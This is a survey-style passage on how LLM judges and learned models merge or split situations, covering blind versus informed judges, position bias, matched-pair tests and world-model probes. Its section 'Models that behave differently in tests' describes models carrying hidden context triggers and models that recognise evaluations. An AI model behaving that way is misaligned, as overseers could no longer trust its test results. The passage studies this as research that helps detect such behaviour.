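If any answer deserves different verdicts under two sources, those sources must look different to the judge. Meeting this condition makes correct verdicts possible but doesn't guarantee them, because the judge still has to use the information it receives.

The condition comes from a theorem that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved in 1970 about regulators, such as thermostats, that keep some quantity within bounds. They showed that the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system, and that two states can share a response if the outcome doesn't depend on telling them apart.

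Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that every good regulator must be a model of its system. Richens and colleagues, who proved a related result about agents in 2025, say the theorem shows only that an agent that makes outcomes as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy. The condition for judges holds either way, because a judge can't respond to a difference it never receives.

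### The same judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues compared blind and informed judges on seven public datasets. In each comparison, both judges used the same model and instructions, but only the informed judge received w.

The clearest result comes from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. On 1,100 claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

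The most expensive of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the document, it scored only 0.012 higher than Gemini and far below every judge that was given the document. By the data-processing inequality, even a more capable model can't recover a document from an input that contains no information about it.

A judge can partly make up for a missing document with what it learned in training, since some claims are about well-known facts. That may be why the blind judges did slightly better than guessing. A judge with more knowledge might do better still, and three similar scores don't show that blind judges can't score higher. But even an expert on building costs couldn't know what the three retrieved passages contained.

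The researchers also tried to strengthen a blind judge by checking whether each answer contradicted itself. With this check, the judge found 30% of the errors in answers written from retrieved passages, down from 65%, though it also raised about two-thirds fewer false alarms. The errors contradicted the passages but not the rest of the answer.

The measured benefit of showing the judge the source depends on how we count the errors it finds. On the same kind of answers, the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% under one scoring method, but lowered it slightly, from 95% to 92%, under a stricter method based on quoted text. Without the source, the judge quoted so much of each answer that its quotes covered most errors without identifying them. LLM-AggreFact avoids this problem because the judge gives a simple verdict on each claim.

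### How much of the source a judge needs

A judge's input can be adequate even if it leaves out most of the source. For example, if an answer is only about the cost of a second floor, a passage about roof tiles makes no difference to the verdict.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 answers by giving the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the target the researchers had set in advance. One likely reason is that the support for a claim sometimes lies elsewhere in the source, so the judge sees the same three sentences whether or not the claim has support. When the researchers removed the closest sentences and kept the other 89%, false alarms nearly tripled.

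A correct answer written by a person isn't always a good substitute for the source. In a test on news summaries, a judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.769 with the original article and 0.552 with a human-written summary instead, about the same as with neither. A summary omits most of an article, so a sentence that is faithful to the article can look unsupported. On questions with one correct answer, the reference answer worked better than the source (0.919 against 0.852).

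When the judge received both the article and the human-written summary, it scored only 0.618, down from 0.769 with the article alone. The input still contained the whole article, so missing information can't explain the drop. The judge seems to have compared sentences with the short summary instead of searching the article, and so lost a distinction that it had drawn fairly well from the article alone.

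Judges also made little use of the source in some other tasks. Seeing the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 for dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents. In translations from English into German and Russian, the judge found fewer errors when it had the English sentence.

### Acting on a blind judge's reports

A wrong verdict does more damage if another system acts on it. Kumar and colleagues had language models revise their answers after feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scored the revisions automatically, without a judge. The table shows the share of constraints met or answers correct after one round.

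| Feedback | Instruction following | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct report from an automatic checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the instruction-following test, each answer had to meet constraints such as a required format or length. After the blind judge's feedback, the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. When only told to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The blind judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and the models broke the other 146 while making changes elsewhere. Over three rounds on a smaller set, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 68% with blind feedback and rose to 90% when the models were only told to revise.

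The judge's input did not let it tell false complaints from valid ones. The models still had the original instructions and could have rejected the false complaints, but they often acted on them anyway.

This blind judge didn't receive the instruction, which would be unusual in practice. In a more realistic version, the judge received the user's request but not the constraints, as if they were in a separate system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 percentage points, and ended 14 points lower than when the models were only told to revise.

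Blind feedback was clearly worse than a bare request to revise, with no feedback, only in instruction following. The two did about equally well in question answering, and the bare request did far more damage in arithmetic. A model can check its answer against an instruction by rereading the instruction. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it has nothing similar to consult after finishing a calculation, so a request to revise mainly encourages it to change a correct answer.

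The benefit of informed feedback also depended on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini, informed feedback raised scores on all three tasks, by 7, 16 and 6 points, while blind feedback again lowered all three.

The researchers work at a company, Hosho, and recorded their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they made them. Of the 81 predictions they tested, only 32 met the standard they had set, although 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed. The main comparisons between blind and informed judges held up much better, so they deserve more weight than the theory.

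### Judges that had the marking scheme

Judges can also fail when they seem to have everything they need. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four judges graded 224 high-school students' solutions to 14 exam problems. They saw each problem and a reference answer with a step-by-step marking scheme. For comparison, they also graded 224 machine-written solutions to the same problems. Human experts had marked both sets. The table shows how often each judge was wrong by two points or more.

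| Judge | Student solutions | Machine-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second person re-marked 50 of the student solutions, gave 82% of them the same score, and never differed by two points or more. So people can apply the marking scheme consistently, and ambiguity in the scheme doesn't explain most of the judges' errors.

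The judges may still have lacked the experts' marking conventions. Their prompt included the rule that a mark requires all earlier steps to be correct, but also instructions to focus on understanding and credit correct reasoning, which could encourage leniency. Adding two marked solutions to the same problem made little difference. Gemini's rate of large errors fell only to 26.0%, and Qwen's rose to 27.5%. This is some evidence that missing conventions were not the main cause, although two examples may be too few to convey them.

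Mao and colleagues instead suggest distribution shift as the explanation, since the judges are more used to machine-written reasoning than to students' reasoning. They measured how predictable the next step in a flawed part of a solution was to a small language model. The average was 0.33 for machine-written solutions and 0.11 for students' solutions. Students' mistakes were also more varied.

These measurements fit the explanation but don't establish it, because they compare two groups and don't show that the judges did worse on the less predictable solutions within each group. Students may skip more steps or leave more gaps in their proofs, which would give a lenient judge more chances to be wrong.

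The researchers also rewrote 72 badly graded student solutions in a standard textbook style, and Gemini was still wrong by two points or more on 64 of them. This suggests that untidy presentation wasn't the main problem. It doesn't rule out distribution shift, because the rewriting made the students' steps even less predictable, with average predictability falling from 0.11 to 0.06.

Some of the judge's comments suggest that it identified errors but did not fully account for them in its scores. One student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, when it equals sin 2x. Gemini called this a major error but gave credit for most of the work that followed, awarding 11 points out of 14 where the expert awarded 2. In another case, Gemini noted that a proof was incomplete and that a sum was wrong, but gave 10 points where the expert gave 5.

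The judge stated the distinction in its written reasoning in both cases, just as the tool agent noted a missing phone number before inventing one. The judge deducted some points for the errors, but it may have followed a more lenient marking policy, as many teachers do when a student makes an early mistake and reasons correctly from there. If so, it distinguished the solutions but gave the difference too little weight.

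Mao and colleagues examined 64 student solutions that Gemini had misgraded by at least two points. The main disagreement was about how severely to penalise an error in 26 of them, gaps in the logic in 20, and skipped steps or presentation in 18. They don't report how often the judge had named the error it under-penalised. Distribution shift could also contribute to these failures if judges find it harder to weigh errors in unfamiliar solutions.

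### Splitting: position, length and style

Judges also split cases that deserve the same verdict, for example when they change their verdict because the answers swapped places. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgment biases, where an irrelevant feature changes the verdict, from judgment errors, where the judge misjudges the quality of an answer. An error such as missing a false statement may come from merging a right answer with a wrong one.

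In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges for position bias by presenting each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge should pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of this, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19. Asking a judge the same question again wouldn't reveal the bias, because both Flash and Qwen gave very consistent verdicts when asked again.

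The same study found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's preference for it. But length can still mislead judges when the worse answer is deliberately made longer. Zhou and colleagues built cases where irrelevant cues favored the worse answer, using twelve cues that included length, invented citations, a confident tone and a claim that most people prefer the worse answer. The cues overturned 10.2% of the correct verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most robust general-purpose model they tested, and 42.4% of those by Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically as a judge.

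These are older models, and some of the reversals may be due to instability. For Claude, the cues turned 384 correct verdicts into wrong ones but also 291 wrong verdicts into correct ones. For Prometheus, the figures were 1,251 and 352, which is much stronger evidence that the cues biased it towards the worse answers.

Splitting can reverse a comparison between two systems. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared two customer-service agents, measuring success by whether they left the database in the correct state. Their success rates differed by nine points. One judge penalised a procedural habit that the database check doesn't measure, and so ranked the less successful agent higher. This counts as splitting only if the habit doesn't matter. If it broke a rule that customers care about, the database check would instead be merging different cases.

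Fixing a judge's splitting doesn't fix its merging. If a judge always prefers the first answer, averaging its verdicts over both orders produces a tie, which still doesn't show which answer is right. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a judge based on vector similarity reversed only 0.02% of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed. But on JudgeBench, where each pair has one correct answer and one wrong one, it picked the correct answer 47.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

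### Matched correct and incorrect answers

The best judges now do very well on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues tested models released up to spring 2026 on its 350 pairs, which include mathematics and coding problems. They also measured how often the judges agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Correct on JudgeBench | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Position bias, in percentage points |
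|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 84.9% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 84.8% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 83.6% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 83.2% | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 81.0% | 19.2 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people's preferences almost equally often, but their accuracy at identifying the correct answer differed by 30 points. Agreement with human preferences is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

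A judge can often use irrelevant features to predict which answer people preferred. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that simple models using only surface features reproduced 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets. In RewardBench, choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. A fair test of merging therefore needs pairs of answers that match in these features.

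Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific claims and asked seven judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed the correct verdict, for example by extending a claim about one river basin to all basins, or by saying that a method "substantially and consistently" improves performance when the evidence doesn't show this. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict.

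The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that called for a change. They were 12 points better at detecting that a claim covered more cases than that it had become more certain. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 100% on the harmless edits and 0% on the others, so we need both figures to assess a judge.

The 31.9% may understate what the judges detected. The researchers asked for a numerical score and used a threshold to convert it into a verdict, so a judge could lower its score slightly without changing the verdict. A system that acts only on the verdict would still treat the two claims as the same.

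Judges may also be much more likely to credit an answer with a point it lacks than to overlook one it contains. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short science answers to fit ten-point checklists, and replaced about 65% of the missing points with a similar sentence on the same topic. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the judge, accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present. If every point it wrongly accepted had a replacement sentence, it accepted about 16% of the replacements.

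Zhu also shows why consistency statistics can miss these errors. A common measure of how well test items agree with each other was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for a set of entirely correct verdicts. The measure depends heavily on the set of answers, and without correct labels there is no way to separate that influence from the effect of the judge's mistakes.

Wrong answers may become harder to detect as the systems that write them improve. Li asked judges to assess code changes without seeing whether the code passed its tests. The judges accepted more of the failed changes when more capable agents had written them. In a follow-up with eight versions of a coding agent, the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance averaged 0.94. Stronger agents' failures probably look more like successes. Test results would help the judge tell the two apart, although tests can miss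 errors.

Combining several judges helps less if they merge the same cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the median verdict of three LLM judges with that of the best single judge. In one set of comparisons, the median never did better and was up to 12.8 points worse. This favours the single judge, because the researchers picked it using the same data. But all four judges in that comparison were wrong together on 17–32% of the items with graded scores in every dataset except one, where it was 64%. Some of these shared errors may come from faulty labels, but for the rest, choosing among the four verdicts could never produce the right one.

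## Detecting aliasing from behaviour

Outsiders usually can't probe a commercial model's internal state, but they can often detect aliasing from its behaviour. Some tests need only the model's inputs and outputs, while others also need its rewards, or permission to train it further.

### Scoring matched pairs

The two cases in a matched pair differ only in one fact that should change the correct response. Lu and colleagues built such pairs for tool agents by editing recorded tasks, starting from a step where the agent should call a program. If they removed a value the user had supplied, the agent should ask the user for it. If they removed the result of an earlier lookup, the agent should look the value up. If they took the program away, it should decline, and if they added a result that already completed the request, it should stop.

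Suppose the correct answer is A for the first case and B for the second, and the system answers each case separately. Let p be the probability that it answers A to the first case, and q the probability that it answers A to the second. If A and B are the only possible answers, then

expected share of items right = (p + 1 − q)/2,

chance of getting both right = p(1 − q).

A system that merges two cases, one where A is correct and one where B is, answers A with the same probability p in both. If A and B are the only possible answers, its expected item score is 50% whatever p is, and its chance of getting both cases right is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. If the system is deterministic, p is 0 or 1, so it never gets both right. The 25% limit still holds when there are more than two possible answers, because the probabilities of A and B can't add up to more than 1.

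A noisy system that responds to the difference does better. If it is right 70% of the time on each case and its errors are independent, it gets both cases right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs.

The table shows what to expect from four systems on 200 pairs, or 400 items.

| System | Items right | Both right | Same answer to both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges every pair, always gives one answer | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
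| Merges every pair, tosses a coin | 200 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Responds to the difference, 70% right on each case | 280 | 98 | 84 | 18 |
| Perfect on 80 pairs, merges the other 120 and always gives one answer | 280 | 80 | 120 | 0 |

Actual counts will vary by chance. If the probability of getting both right is b, the standard error of the count is √(200 · b(1 − b)). The standard error is about 6 for the coin tosser, which will get between 38 and 62 pairs right about 95% of the time. It is about 7 for the noisy system, whose 95% range is 84 to 112. These ranges are far from overlapping, so 200 pairs are easily enough to tell the two apart.

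The last two systems are harder to tell apart. They have the same item score, and the number of pairs with both answers right differs by only 18, which is less than two standard errors. The number of pairs with both answers wrong is more informative. The noisy system should have about 18 of these, and the probability that it has none is less than one in a hundred million.

When both answers in a pair are wrong, the system gave different answers but the wrong way round. A system that merges every pair should get both wrong as often as it gets both right, so comparing the two counts tests whether the system responds to the difference at all. Suppose a judge gets both right in 70 pairs, gets both wrong in 10, and gives the same answer twice in 120. If it merged every pair, the 80 pairs with different answers would split about 40 to 40, with a standard error of 4.5. A count of 70 is more than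 six standard errors above 40, so the judge detects the difference in at least some pairs.

But the judge may not have merged all 120 pairs that got the same answer. A judge that is right on 90% of supported claims and 40% of unsupported ones would give the same answer in 58% of pairs, even if it responded a little to the difference in every pair. Asking for a numerical score as well as a verdict would help show whether the judge responded to the difference.

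The share of pairs in which a model gives both items the same answer is twice the gap between its item score and its pair score, so we can calculate it from published results. CLIP, for example, was right on 49% of the left–right photos and on both photos in 1.9% of pairs. It must therefore have given the same answer to both photos in about 94% of pairs.

Testers should present the two cases separately. A system given both together may guess that the answers differ, and could then get both right half the time even if it can't distinguish the cases.

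### When the next step looks the same

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a test that looks only one step ahead will miss the merging of two situations if they allow exactly the same next steps and differ only later. They study models that learn to predict sequences, such as the moves of a game, where a finite automaton determines which moves are valid.

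Their tests rest on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. Two sequences of moves are equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both. In the smallest automaton that describes the game, equivalent sequences lead to the same state. Any two different states have a distinguishing continuation, which is valid from one state but not the other, but the shortest one may be many moves long.

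They illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the whole board is full. A move is valid if its column still has space. Suppose a model knows nothing about the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, each can hold any number of disks from 0 to 1,000, and only one of these 1,001 possibilities is a full column. In (1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3% of positions, no column is full, so the model's next move is almost always valid.

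This model treats every position as the same state. Suppose column 1 has three spaces left on one board and ten on another, and the other columns are the same. Four consecutive moves in column 1 are valid on the second board but not on the first. No shorter sequence of moves distinguishes the two boards, so testing only the next move would not reveal the error.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that predicts the next move correctly after every possible sequence would also get every longer continuation right. But a model can be right in almost every position without tracking the state at all, because its errors are concentrated in rare positions.

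They therefore propose two tests. Both count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

The *compression* test detects splitting:

1. Pick a state and two different sequences that lead to it.
2. Generate 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence.
3. Check whether the model also accepts them after the second. A single rejection counts as a failure.

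The *distinction* test detects merging:

1. Pick two different states and a sequence that leads to each.
2. List the shortest continuations that are valid from the first state but not from the second.
3. Measure recall, the share of these that the model accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second.
4. Measure precision by finding continuations that the model itself treats as distinguishing, and checking how many really are.

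The know-nothing Connect-4 model has a recall of zero, because it accepts every continuation after every sequence.

### A taxi model of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence listed the origin, the destination and then the turns. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

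| Training routes | Next turn valid | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Altered shortest | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

By the usual tests, all three models seem to have learned the map. The new tests suggest that the first two confuse different positions and also treat a single position as several when it is reached by different routes. The third distinguishes positions almost perfectly but still makes the second error for half of them. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, its score for compression, which measures this second error, was 100%, so the usual kind of test would have missed the problem.

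The low distinction scores of the first two models are weaker evidence of merging than they seem. A model trained on shortest routes is unlikely to give a pointless turn a probability above 1%, even if the turn is legal and the model tracks its position exactly. It would then reject many valid continuations and score badly even if it merged no states. This doesn't explain the compression scores, since two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should have the same shortest continuation.

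The researchers also tested the models with detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that left the destination reachable. The model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99% of the time without detours, 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and 8% with a 10% chance. The model trained on random walks still produced a valid route 97% of the time with a 50% chance.

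The training data for shortest routes averaged about 41 tokens per trip, so a 1% chance of a detour per turn affects roughly a third of trips. Since about 30% of trips failed, a single detour was probably enough to ruin most of the trips that had one. A model that kept track of its position would continue from the new intersection. This model seems to have treated an intersection reached by a detour differently from the same intersection reached in the usual way, which is splitting. The failure resembles the Frozen T-Maze agent's, because the streets were familiar and only the path was new.

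The researchers found the same contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games scored 0% on compression and 27% on distinction recall, while one trained on synthetic games scored 98% and 100%. Again, the first model may have rejected some legal moves because strong players rarely make them.

Vafa and colleagues avoided this objection by asking language models directly whether something was possible. They gave the models statements about where three people were sitting and asked whether a further statement could also be true. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed all the seats, but its distinction recall was 56%. Each distinguishing statement works like a matched pair, because the model has to accept it in one context and reject it in the other. If the errors were independent, a recall of 56% would mean that about 75% of individual verdicts were right.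 GPT-4 therefore didn't merge all of these states, but the figure doesn't show whether it merged some of them or was just unreliable.

### What a model treats as alike when it learns something new

A model may need to make more distinctions for a new task than for the one it was trained on. A follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tests which situations a model treats as alike when it learns a new task. The paper calls this method an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't examine the model's internal state.

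For Othello, the procedure was as follows:

1. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled examples.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences of moves.
4. Repeat this for 100 sets of random labels.

The model should always make the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board. When two sequences lead to different boards, its predictions should match only about half the time, because the labels are independent. If the predictions match much more often, the model is generalising as though the boards were the same. Each property has its own score, rescaled so that 1 is perfect.

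| Model | Same board treated alike, before → after pretraining | Different boards told apart, before → after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

Pretraining taught all five models to make legal moves more than 99% of the time, but it also made them worse at telling boards apart. Four of them got better at recognising the same board, so their errors partly shifted from splitting one board to merging different ones. The fifth, the transformer, did not improve at recognising the same board.

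Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping boards with the same legal next moves, since predicting legal moves doesn't require telling such boards apart. The results fit this. The transformer scored 0.46 on different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on boards with different legal moves, and the other four models showed the same pattern. However, boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways, which could explain part of the gap.

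These scores measure a tendency that can change with more fine-tuning data. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.36 with 10 fine-tuning examples and 0.85 with 500. The model could therefore learn to separate many of the boards it had grouped together, so pretraining had not permanently erased the differences between them.

The method also works when the state is a set of continuous quantities. A transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly. After it was fine-tuned on new quantities that depended on the planets' masses, positions and velocities, it merged very different states, making similar predictions for them, and split very similar states, making different predictions for them. When it had to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

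### Comparing two estimates of value

The agent in McCallum's maze expected 0.35 from turning right at the first junction and received 0.2. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of mismatch into a test for hidden state that requires only the agent's observations, actions and rewards.

An agent can estimate the value of an observation by averaging the total reward that followed it (the Monte Carlo method) or by adding the immediate reward to its estimate for the next observation (TD(0)). TD(0) assumes that the next observation contains everything relevant about the past. If it does, the two methods agree.

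Allen and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze. The agent starts on a blue or a red square, each equally likely, and walks down a corridor to a junction. After blue, going up earns 4 and going down costs 0.1. After red, it is the other way round. The junction looks the same in both cases. For an agent that always goes up, the estimates without discounting are:

| Observation | Average of actual totals | Estimate from the next observation |
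|---|---|---|
| Blue start | 4 | 1.95 |
| Red start | −0.1 | 1.95 |
| Junction | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The second method averages 4 and −0.1 at the junction and passes the result back to both starting squares. The mismatch appears at the start, where the agent can still tell the situations apart, and not at the junction.

A setting called λ moves smoothly between the two methods, from λ = 0 for TD(0) to λ = 1 for Monte Carlo. The *lambda discrepancy* is the size of the difference between the action values learned with two settings:

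Λ = ‖Q^λ₁ − Q^λ₂‖.

Allen and colleagues prove that Λ is zero in every ordinary MDP, and that if it is nonzero for one policy, it is nonzero for almost all policies. The second proof uses the same argument as the proof that language models almost never give two prompts the same vector, with the policy's action probabilities in place of the model's parameters. So if Λ happens to be zero for one policy but not for all of them, a small random change to that policy will almost certainly make Λ nonzero and reveal the aliasing.

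However, the agent could still benefit from more information when the discrepancy is zero. Λ is also zero if the hidden states always occur in the same proportions, whatever happened before. For example, if each sealed box has a one in a thousand chance of containing glass, independently of the others, the robot's past gives no information about the next box, and both methods give the same values. A glass detector would still prevent every breakage. The test finds distinctions that the agent could recover with a better memory, but it can miss those that require a new sensor.

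It also misses some distinctions that memory could recover. In the Parity Check problem, the agent sees two colours in succession, then has to go up if they belong to the same colour family and down if they don't. Neither colour alone helps predict the right choice, so every observation has a value of zero under both methods. Allen and colleagues found that slight changes to the problem, or almost any random one-bit memory, made the discrepancy appear. They believe cases like Parity Check are rare.

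The proofs apply to value estimates that have fully converged. During training, estimates can disagree because they are still inaccurate. The test also does not help with ordinary RLHF, where each answer ends the episode. There is no next observation to estimate from, so both methods average the reward.

Training agents to reduce the discrepancy can also teach them what to remember. Allen and colleagues did this with recurrent agents in four difficult tasks, including versions of Battleship and Pac-Man with limited views. These agents did significantly better than similar agents trained without the extra objective. In the larger of two tasks where a rover has to find good rocks, the agents without the objective learned to leave at once for a small reward and never improved.

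If the reward used in the test does not depend on danger, two situations that differ only in danger will produce no discrepancy. Developers could repeat the comparison with a separate safety cost in place of the reward.

### Restoring the missing information

The most direct test is to supply the fact or history that may be missing and see whether the error disappears. The comparisons of blind and informed judges, and of robots with and without past images, were tests of this kind.

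*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to choose test problems for agents with memory. It calls a problem *memory improvable* if an agent does better with more information about the state when everything else is roughly equal. If extra information makes no difference, a better memory is unlikely to help either.

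One example is a one-player version of Battleship with three levels of information. At the lowest level, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. At the middle level, it sees a grid of all its past hits and misses. At the highest level, it also sees where the ships are. The performance gap between the first two levels shows how much the agent loses by forgetting, and a good memory could close it. The gap between the last two comes from information the agent never received, so even a perfect memory usually couldn't close it.

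Restoring information doesn't always give such a clear result. In simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues compared agents that received the full state with recurrent agents that received only part of it, such as positions without velocities. The recurrent agents often did better despite having less information, so the type of network must have mattered more. The size of the network and the number of simulations run in parallel also changed the results considerably. A restoration test should therefore keep all three the same in both conditions.

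A policy usually has to be retrained before it can use a new input. Comparing the retrained policy with the original shows how much the information helps that kind of agent, but the two may also differ in other ways. With a language model, we can put the missing fact in the prompt and leave the model unchanged.

Adding the missing fact to a prompt may improve the model's answer because the prompt is longer or clearer, as when commas helped models count repeated words. Two controls are to add an irrelevant fact of the same length and to add a false version of the missing fact. If the answer changes to match the missing fact, whether the version given is true or false, and the irrelevant fact has no effect, then the fact itself caused the change.

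Suppose a judge sees 200 pairs whose members need different verdicts, and it gives both members of every pair the same verdict. When we add the fact that distinguishes them, the judge gets both right in 150 pairs. When we add an irrelevant fact instead, it gets both right in none. The judge can therefore use the distinguishing fact when it is stated. If that fact could not be worked out from the original input, the input lost the distinction; otherwise, the judge failed to extract or use it.

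If a model still makes the error after being given the missing fact, it may be ignoring the fact, need a second fact as well, or lack the skill to act correctly. Asking the model to repeat the fact can rule out a failure to read it, but not the other explanations.

### When the same behaviour is correct

A test can count identical responses to two situations as an error only after someone has decided that the situations call for different responses. Two Othello boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable for a program that only lists legal moves, but not for one that has to determine who is ahead. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the inductive bias probe requires first specifying a model of the world to compare against.

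A test can report merging that does no harm. A taxi model that confuses two intersections only on routes no driver would take may still be a good route planner. A test can also miss harmful merging because the tester overlooked a distinction the system also fails to make. If the people who write the matched pairs don't know that a kind of vulnerability exists, none of their pairs will test for it.

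### Lost in the representation or lost in use

A system may fail to represent a distinction, or it may represent the distinction but not use it. These two failures can produce exactly the same behaviour, so telling them apart requires probing the system's internal state or changing the system in some way.

A probe recovered the current intersection from the first taxi model's internal state 91% of the time. The model's poor results on the behavioural tests therefore can't all be due to lost information about position.

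Further training gives some indirect evidence of aliasing. A system that learns to separate two situations from a few examples probably represented the difference already, while one that needs many examples may have learned it from scratch. Written reasoning can also help, as it did with the tool agent that invented a phone number, but a model may still represent a distinction that doesn't appear in its reasoning.

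### Models that behave differently in tests

All of these tests assume that a system will behave in deployment as it does in the test. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models for which this is false. In a known effect called emergent misalignment, a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, may start to misbehave on unrelated questions. Mixing in harmless training data seems to prevent this, because the model then does well on the standard test questions.

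In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes. The 20% of recipes that contained fish also contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model was then asked general questions, each in an ordinary version and a version related to fish or the sea. The table shows how often it gave a misaligned answer to three of these questions.

| Question | Ordinary version | Sea-related version |
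|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| Whom from history to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |
| What to do when bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

A tester who used only the ordinary versions would have found no misaligned answers. A small test of the sea-related versions could also have missed them, because at a rate of 1.4%, a sample of 100 answers contains none about a quarter of the time.

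The effect was larger with insecure code. After training on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25% when the prompt included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code didn't remove the effect either.

This is splitting, because the model responds to a feature of the context that shouldn't matter. A test that varies the context but keeps the correct behaviour the same is better suited to finding it than ordinary matched pairs, in which the correct answer changes. Dubiński and colleagues knew which contexts to try because they had chosen the training data. Someone testing a finished commercial model would have to guess, and the cue can be hard to predict. In their experiments, when training prompts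 presented the bad behaviour as acceptable, later prompts of a similar form could trigger misalignment even if their meaning was the opposite.

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. If it can tell a test from real use, it could get all 200 pairs right in the test, and so score the same as a model that never merges them, but still merge them in deployment. Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it recreated the PyPI incident in a simulation and its newer models recognised that it was simulated.

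Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognise by taking real requests from deployment and pairing each with a copy that differs in one fact, so that the pairs resemble ordinary use as closely as possible. But the model might still notice the edit, and testers couldn't tell from a perfect score whether it had.

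## How often failures come from aliasing

A behavioural test can show that a system merges two situations, but not what share of its failures comes from merging. To estimate that share, we have to decide which failures to count, how to restore the lost distinction, and how to treat failures with several causes.

### What a frequency claim needs

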